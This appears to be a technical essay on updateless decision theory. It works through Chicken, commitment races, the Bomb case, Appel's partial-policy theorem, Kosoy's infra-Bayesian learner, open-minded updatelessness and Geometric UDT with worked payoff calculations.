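| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

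In the game of Chicken, an updateful driver swerves if it sees that the other driver is certain to go straight. An opponent who knows this can win by throwing out their own steering wheel, and the updateful driver loses 1 each time this happens.

Now consider an updateless driver who gives probability q to the other driver being one who waits. Two drivers who both wait will both swerve. The values of its two main policies are:

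- Commit to going straight: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10.
- Wait, and swerve if the other has committed: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1.

Committing is better when q is greater than 0.9. If both drivers start with q = 0.95, each values committing at 0.45 and waiting at −0.05, so both throw out their steering wheels and each loses 10. If both start with q = 0.8, they wait and lose nothing. In both cases, each driver follows the policy that is best by its own prior.

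*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger in general terms, for agents who judge every action by its expected consequences and don't care how the present situation arose. Such agents are bullies, because they make threats that they expect to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. An agent may discover an opponent's commitment merely by thinking carefully about the opponent, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

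Commitments to fairness can clash too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different standard formulas for fairness. Suppose they have $100 to divide, the second system can use at most $50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets about $67 and the second about $33. If the first system insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second on the Nash solution, their demands total about $117.

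Some commitments help, and *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that cooperates if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy. But it warns that the ability to make such commitments could also let the parties lock in incompatible demands.

### The dispute between Soto and Yudkowsky

The game of Chicken shows the trade-off behind Soto's claim that no rule for using evidence suits every prior. A driver that responds to its opponent avoids a crash but can be exploited. Ignoring the opponent prevents that exploitation but risks a crash. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't remove the trade-off, because if that decision depends on what the driver has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence.

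If an agent knew that the trillionth digit of pi would be useful only on a quiz show, it could commit to using the digit only there. But an agent usually doesn't know in advance where a piece of information will help or harm it.

Yudkowsky's reply, that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, holds in Chicken. A driver whose best policy is to go straight can watch the opponent throw out the steering wheel and still go straight. Yudkowsky allows an exception for a perverse opponent who punishes the agent for having learned something, but says that such an opponent should lose by doing so. Soto's worry about priors remains, though. The two drivers with q = 0.95 crash because the best policy under each driver's prior is to ignore what they might learn, not because they know too much.

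Yudkowsky also doubts that intelligent agents would get stuck in this way. He once suspected that rational players could do better than betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and looked for a way. He recommends likewise suspecting that rational agents can do better in commitment races. Kokotajlo agrees that sufficiently sophisticated agents might escape, since his argument was meant for agents who think only about consequences, in his narrow sense. But he is less sure that a good solution exists.

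Soto answers that some tasks don't get easier as an agent becomes more intelligent. A better Go player will find it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter bargainers may find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to trick each other. One of these abilities could grow faster than the other, but neither Soto nor Yudkowsky has shown which will.

Soto also likens committing early to gambling on very risky bets to maximise expected wealth. More cautious gamblers tend to last longer. With the payoffs above, the updateful driver never loses more than 1 in a game, while a committed driver risks losing 10. But if nearly every opponent commits, the updateful driver loses 1 in nearly every game, so caution doesn't guarantee survival. Soto is right about the single game. Yudkowsky explains how an updateless agent can use information safely once it has a policy,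 but two such agents can still choose policies that ruin them both.

### Are the losses from updating on mathematics rare?

An agent could avoid the losses in the boxes, the desert and the stock market while still updating on its own calculations. The commenter who proposed this to Soto was willing to lose in counterlogical muggings because they saw no reason to expect many of them. In return, the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would not be tempted to commit itself before thinking about the other side.

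Soto replied that mugging is only the simplest form of the problem, and that bargaining often has the same structure. The commenter was unconvinced, because Soto's bargaining examples seemed to show that ignoring calculations leads to terrible decisions, not that agents need to ignore them.

The commenter has the stronger argument about Chicken. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent is a more serious difficulty. An agent that works out the prediction and acts on it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If one game in a thousand is like this, the habit costs an average of $999 a game. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often weaker reasoners accurately predict stronger ones, and nobody has estimated this.

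### An agent that cares only about its own branch

A more radical objection is that an updateful agent loses nothing it has reason to care about. MacAskill defends what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of its situation and of what each action will bring should choose the action with the highest payoff. He illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn to death anyone who takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the person would take the right one. She made an error once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The person can see the bomb and will never meet another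 predictor.

Under functional decision theory, the person should take the left box. Suppose the simulation also saw a bomb, and burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. A policy of taking the left box even on seeing a bomb costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, because the predictor almost always foresees that choice and leaves the bomb out. A policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100, so the left-box policy is better unless D is more than about 10²⁶. If ten billion people with the left-box policy each played once a second, one of them would see a bomb about every three million years.

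MacAskill considers this recommendation worse than any that causal or evidential decision theory gives. Demski replied that taking the left box is best according to the same probabilities that define the problem. Bomb begins after the prediction has been made, and a predictor that accurate would almost never put someone who takes the left box in that position. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also stresses that the person's and the predictor's answers must match if they compute the same function.

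MacAskill thinks prior expected utility is a poor standard anyway. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that by the prior they should still choose avocado. Demski answered that this confuses a policy with an action, since the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answer works for sandwiches because no predictor links the two outcomes, but it doesn't help the person looking at the bomb.

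A commenter noticed that the case leaves out what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it took the left box, so a bomb can be there only because the predictor made a mistake. An updateless agent would then take the right box, and the disagreement disappears. If the simulation saw a bomb, the person can't be sure they aren't the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves might reason that a simulation loses nothing by either choice, since it is about to end anyway, while a real person who takes the left box will burn, and so they would take the right box.

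UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness directly, because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world and can't mark one person in a history as "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about its copies. Another commenter said that even a selfish person would bind themselves to take the left box before opening their eyes. The first agreed, but said that someone who hadn't done so could still reasonably take the right box, and saw no argument against that choice unless such values are mistaken. The second then suggested giving UDT a utility function that counts only the copies who failed to bind themselves and have seen the bomb. UDT would then recommend the right box too, but the person would have changed what they care about in order to use the theory.

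So such a person loses nothing by updating once they have seen the bomb, and neither does someone who has seen Omega's coin land tails and cares only about that branch. But they can still lose by updating in other cases. When the driver stops in the desert, the traveller doesn't yet know whether it is in the branch where it reaches the city. If it is updateful and can't bind itself, it will probably die there, which is a loss even to someone who cares about no other branch.

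## Can an agent update on some things and not on others?

An agent may die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem if it updates on everything, but if it never updates, it may burn a tenth of its income to please lizards it will never meet. Eventual Learning is a compromise in which the agent delays each update. Under other proposals, the agent updates on some kinds of information and not others, or settles on its prior in a different way.

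### What the predictor holds fixed

When Omega imagines a coin landing the other way, it usually keeps the rest of the world the same. Appel showed that an agent can safely update on whatever Omega keeps the same.

His example has two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it with probability 3/4. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, but only if the agent would have given up the $1 had the second bit been 0. The agent may look at the first bit before deciding anything.

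| Policy | First bit is 1 | First bit is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that looks at the first bit, and then chooses a policy for the second bit alone, is updateful about the first bit and updateless about the second. It averages 62.5 cents a game, while an agent that doesn't look can do no better than 50 cents.

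The theorem generalises this. Let x be the information the agent may look at and y everything else. A partial policy π gives an action for each observation of y, and the reward R(π, y) depends only on the partial policy in use and on y. Then

Σ P(x) · max E[R(π, y) | x] ≥ max E[R(π, y)],

where the sum runs over x and each maximum is over partial policies. The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing blind. For the proof, take the partial policy that is best without looking. After seeing x, the agent can keep it, or switch if another does better given x. So it does at least as well for every x, and therefore on average. This is the standard proof that free information can't hurt, with partial policies in place of actions.

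The assumption about R fails when a reward depends on what the agent would have done after a different x. Suppose that whenever the second bit is 1, Omega pays the $2 if the agent would have given up its dollar had both bits been 0. The best plan is now to pay only when the first bit is 0, which earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.375 × 1 = 0.625 on average. But an agent that looks at the first bit before choosing will never pay, because paying is worth −0.25 after a 0, and after a 1 it costs money and wins nothing. Because it looks first, this agent averages zero, which is 62.5 cents a game less than the best plan earns.

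A fully updateless agent gets 62.5 cents from either Omega, because it can write "pay only if the first bit is 1", or the reverse, into its policy before it looks. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer updating to UDT when the agent can plan for everything. It matters for an agent that can't, such as one that hasn't yet done most of its mathematics. Appel advises that agent to calculate as much as it can about whatever is the same in Omega's imagined world before choosing a policy. Demski's policy selection stops this early calculation after a set amount of thinking, whereas Appel would stop it at the facts that Omega changes.

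To follow this advice, the agent has to know which facts those are. It usually does with a coin. But Appel doubts that Omega can change a digit of pi without changing the rest of mathematics, so in that case there may be no definite list of those facts. He also notes that his theorem uses ordinary probabilities and doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

### A prior about physics, learning about mathematics

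Kosoy divides information by subject, so that the agent keeps its prior about physics but learns about logic. She does this because the physical world may contain traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither kind of learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when one wrong move could be permanent. An agent in that position has to rely on its prior. Learning from calculations is less risky, because an agent with enough computing time can run any program that eventually stops, and if running it has no side effects, the agent is no worse off afterwards.

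The formal version builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis and works out from it which computations the physical universe runs. The agent can then locate itself among those computations.

Kosoy divides the agent into three parts and its life into two phases:

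1. In training, a Learner sends programs to a Simulator, which runs them and returns the results. These are thought experiments, such as a rough simulation of how some plan would go.
2. After a training time τ, the Learner hands a finished program to a Controller.
3. In deployment, the Controller runs that program, receiving observations from the world and taking actions in it.

The Learner sees nothing of the outside world during training. The program it writes is in effect a policy, chosen before any observation arrives.

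The no-regret condition sets a standard for the Learner. Take a hypothesis Θ about mathematics, and let L(τ) be the agent's expected loss if it trains for time τ, calculated from Θ and from its fixed prior about physics. Let L\*(τ) be the lowest expected loss that any choice at that stage could have achieved. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is that for each Θ the agent considers,

(1/N) · Σ [L(τ) − L\*(τ)] ≤ ε(Θ, N),

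where the sum runs over training times below N and ε shrinks to zero as N grows. With enough training, the agent must do nearly as well as one that had known from the start that Θ was true. The full condition is stricter, because it requires low regret even when the agent was unlikely to exist at all.

The prior about physics enters both L and L\* and never changes. As under the updateless rule, the agent is therefore scored on how its program performs across every physical world in the prior, but its beliefs about mathematics have to improve. This agent keeps paying if Omega reuses one fair coin forever. If Omega reuses one digit of pi, Kosoy expects the agent to stop eventually, though it will keep paying if Omega moves to a new digit every round, or even only after a set number of rounds.

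Those verdicts match the frequencies, since about half of all fair coins bring prizes and a single odd digit never does. Kosoy believes, but has not proved, that her condition implies something like Eventual Learning. She also believes that it arguably resolves the conflict Demski found between updatelessness and learning. She leaves open exactly when such an agent would start to act like an updateless one.

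Under this condition, the agent disregards the side effects of its own thought experiments, including any harm to beings that a detailed simulation might contain. Otherwise it couldn't experiment freely enough to learn. Kosoy admits that this departs from choosing purely by the prior, but defends it on grounds of fairness, arguing that an agent should answer for its decisions and not for the thinking behind them. That defence works for Omega's rewards, but if the simulated beings can suffer, the thinking harms them whatever the agent decides.

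A bad prior about physics is a more serious problem. Lizard World is a hypothesis about what exists, so learning more mathematics need not reduce its weight. Wyeth's complaint that an updateless agent never recovers from a faulty prior also applies to everything Kosoy counts as physical, and people disagree about where to draw that line.

### Repairing the prior

In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed a way to repair a faulty prior. They start from the fact that an agent may never have thought of some possibility that matters, which is different from thinking it unlikely. For example, someone can be halfway through a board game before discovering one of its rules. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores such discoveries and carries on with its plan, which may no longer make sense if the rule forbids the next move.

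When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the start to everything it can now think of. Then, among the plans that fit what it has already done, it follows the one with the highest expected utility under that revised prior. This differs from conditioning because the agent acts as though it had held the revised prior all along, and does not otherwise count what it has seen since the start as evidence.

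A game of Chicken shows the difference. The other driver predicts Alice perfectly and moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers. Her best outcome is to dare while he swerves, which gives her a payoff of 0. Her payoff is -1 if she swerves while he dares, and -10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does, so Alice plans to dare. It occurs to her only after he dares that some drivers are crazy and dare regardless.

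Let p be the probability she should have assigned, at the start, to the other driver being crazy. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, her expected payoff is −10p, because a normal driver would swerve and a crazy one would crash into her. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, her payoff is −1, because both kinds of driver would then dare. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

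If Alice thinks the two types should have had equal weight, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks p should have been 5%, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. An updateful driver would swerve in both cases because it sees that the other car isn't stopping. An open-minded driver is still updateless, and can lose badly in a branch to which its prior gave low probability.

Open-mindedness also gives others a new way to exploit an agent. A normal predictor who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé, Clifton and Kollin define a second version of the rule, under which the agent keeps its old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way. But if p should have been 1/2, the old plan is worth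 −5 by Alice's revised prior. They prove that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from exploitation, and they prefer the exploitable version.

The proposal takes the revised prior as an input and doesn't say how to find it. One popular suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, makes room for the new hypothesis while keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility can change those ratios. The proposal takes its name from the "open-minded Bayesianism" that the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed for related problems in ordinary learning. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide found that adding hypotheses in Wenmackers and Romeijn's way loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions converge on those of the true hypothesis.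 They offer a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee. But an updateless agent needs more than good predictions, because it also relies on the weights it gives to branches it will never see.

A prior may need revision even when it covers everything. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the proposers says they had always meant to include "philosophy", meaning reflection on how one ought to set priors. Demski builds his defence around this second kind of revision. He gives the example of a machine whose designers have two candidates for humanity's prior. He thinks the uncertainty here is about which beliefs deserve endorsement, and that it is subtly wrong to treat it as ignorance of one's own beliefs. A person could therefore know their prior exactly and still have grounds to change it.

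Another commenter agreed that we need philosophy to work out what our priors should be, but did not see how this related to learning. They are related because both can rescue an agent from Lizard World. An agent that reflects on why it gave the lizards so much weight may conclude that doing so was a mistake from the start.

This freedom is also the proposal's main weakness. After the coin lands tails, an agent could decide that its prior should have favoured tails all along, which would amount to updating on the result. The agent is supposed to ask what it should have believed at the start, but nobody has supplied a test that separates a real insight about priors from hindsight.

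### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's later proposal avoids some of this by leaving the prior alone and changing how the agent uses it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* contains an early sketch. An agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 on five occasions, all based on the same toss. Suppose the agent chooses its number of payments k to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

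(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k).

The product is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, and it falls to zero for five. So the agent pays twice. If it maximised expected wealth with even odds, it would pay all five times and have nothing left on tails.

*Geometric UDT* turns the sketch into a general rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats each as a party to a negotiation. If the parties can't agree, the agent follows the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would have followed. The gain from any other policy π under hypothesis H is

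G(π, H) = E[U | H, π] − E[U | H, π₀].

The agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution applied to hypotheses instead of people. It must first exclude any policy under which a hypothesis loses, because the product of two losses is positive, as a commenter pointed out.

In the first version of the puppies and rainbows case, each set of values is scored only on what happens in the world where people hold those values. An agent following the updateful policy makes whatever people value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Those are the highest scores possible, so no compromise could improve either one. Geometric UDT and plain UDT both select this policy, which has an expected value of 95.

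In the second version, both sets of values are nosy and count what the machine makes in either world. Let a be the chance that it makes puppies in the rainbow world, and b the chance that it makes them in the puppy world. The gains over the updateful policy are then:

- under the puppy hypothesis, 90(a + b) − 90 = 90(a + b − 1);
- under the rainbow hypothesis, 100(2 − a − b) − 100 = 100(1 − a − b).

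The first gain is negative if a + b is below 1, and the second is negative if a + b is above 1, so they can never both be positive and no trade is possible. The agent can stay with the updateful policy, which scores 95. A plain UDT agent makes only rainbows and scores 100, but the bargaining rule excludes that policy because its gain under the puppy hypothesis is −90.

Bargaining does better than updating when each world suits the other's product. Suppose the values are still nosy, but the rainbow world is a poor place to make rainbows:

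| | Worth of rainbows made there | Worth of puppies made there |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow world | 50 | 90 |
| Puppy world | 100 | 40 |

The updateful policy is worth 50 under the rainbow hypothesis and 40 under the puppy hypothesis. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world raises these values to 100 and 90, a gain of 50 under each hypothesis. No other policy gives a larger product of the two gains. Under this policy, people who value rainbows live among puppies, but they are better off by their own nosy values.

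When bargaining leaves no joint improvement available, its result also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior. In the second version of the original example, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19 and puppies 10/19. Every policy then has the same value, so the cheaper product no longer wins automatically. Geometric UDT is still updateless in the sense that it follows a fixed prior, but no hypothesis on the list can lose out entirely under that prior.

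### How the list of hypotheses decides the outcome

How far Geometric UDT departs from the updateful policy depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. In the original counterfactual mugging, the updateful policy is to refuse to pay. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so Geometric UDT also refuses. If both fall under a single hypothesis, "Omega tosses a fair coin", paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. If one hypothesis covers everything, Geometric UDT is the same as plain UDT. If every possible world is a separate hypothesis, the agent departs from the updateful policy only when no world loses by it.

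Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis in the product by its probability, which makes the division matter less. But the agent still loses on tails, whatever the weights. The designer also still has to decide which uncertainty belongs inside a hypothesis, which is much the same question as what the agent should be updateless about.

Demski says the proposal addresses the problems he raised in 2024. It does keep an agent from burning its income on Earth for a reward from lizards, because burning money is a loss under the Earth hypothesis. The lizards in his original example are harder to deal with because they reward updateful behaviour, which is the agent's starting point. Paying Omega on Earth would then count as a loss under the Lizard World hypothesis, so the agent refuses, even if Lizard World has a weight of one in a billion. The agent does no worse on Earth than an updateful agent,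 but it forgoes the $4,950.

Demski acknowledges that the rule breaks down more generally when hypotheses directly oppose each other. In the earlier example of the profitable swap between the two worlds, we can add one hypothesis on which people value statues and another on which they dislike them exactly as much. Any change in the number of statues is a loss under one of these. A change that doesn't affect statues, such as the swap, has a gain of zero under both, which makes the whole product zero, so the rule is indifferent between the swap and doing nothing. If every set of values on the list has an exact opposite, as Demski expects will often happen with machine learning, no policy can improve on the starting point under one set without a loss under another. He suggests that the agent might need the agreement only of a "winning coalition", chosen so that it almost certainly includes what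 people really value.

### Is 100 the right answer?

Commenters on *Geometric UDT* questioned whether plain UDT had made a mistake in the second version. The one who thought it right to make only rainbows accepted Demski's distinction between odds that describe what people want and odds that describe their uncertainty about it. But the commenter replied that if the values are nosy either way, the distinction seems to make no difference and the machine should still make rainbows.

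Demski answered that his argument has a somewhat frequentist flavour. A frequentist statistician assumes there is a true population average and looks for a method that works whatever that average is. Demski likewise assumes that people have true values and looks for a policy that is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be.

Geometric UDT gives this guarantee relative to the updateful policy, but not relative to plain UDT. If people value rainbows, making only rainbows is worth 200 to them and the bargaining rule's choice is worth 100. If they value puppies, making only rainbows is worth 0 and the rule's choice is worth 90. The rule therefore gives up an even chance of 100 more to avoid an even chance of 90 less. Many people would want that insurance when the whole future is at stake. But utilities are already supposed to reflect the stakes, so the commenter's objection stands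 for anyone who accepts both these utilities and the even odds.

Other commenters blamed the machine's goal. One said that people don't simply assign probabilities to what is right, but want to follow a good process for working it out, and that a correctly built machine would follow that process too. Another proposed giving the machine the goal of matching the values it observes where it is, instead of maximising them everywhere. Either change would solve this example without a new decision theory, though a designer would need to know in advance that people's values aren't really nosy.

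### What an earlier self would object to

Each proposal gives up some dynamic consistency, and the examples allow a rough comparison. The last column shows what the agent loses by the probabilities it started with:

| Proposal | Case that causes the trouble | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Appel's | Omega imagines a different first bit | 62.5 cents a game |
| Kosoy's | Omega reuses one digit of pi | $4,950 for each refusal |
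| Open-minded updatelessness | A normal driver dares to make Alice think of crazy ones | 1 |
| Geometric UDT | Both sets of values are nosy | 5 |

If Appel's agent knows which Omega it faces, it can avoid its loss by choosing its policy before looking. Where his assumption holds, the earlier self doesn't object to the later self updating, and the agent loses nothing by updating.

Before it computed the digit, Kosoy's agent would have wanted to bind itself to keep paying. Kosoy deliberately gives that wish no weight in her condition, which compares what the agent does at each training time only with what it could have done at that time, so that an early mistake in its calculations can't act as a trap.

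Alice could not have objected in advance to thinking of crazy drivers, since she had no idea of them. She might still foresee that some new idea will change her plans, and *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists three reasons she might fix her policy now. Staying open-minded may take more computation, lead her to beliefs or preferences she currently rejects, or change how others treat her. The last reason applies in a commitment race, where a fixed policy is easier for an opponent to simulate and so makes a more effective threat. An open-minded agent in such a race could choose to become closed-minded while it is still unaware of the possibilities that matter most.

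Geometric UDT is consistent once it settles on a policy, because it then follows one fixed prior. Judging by its honest prior, it would give up as much as 5 to become a plain UDT agent before learning what people value. But it will decline if it uses its own bargaining rule, because the change is worth −90 under the puppy hypothesis.
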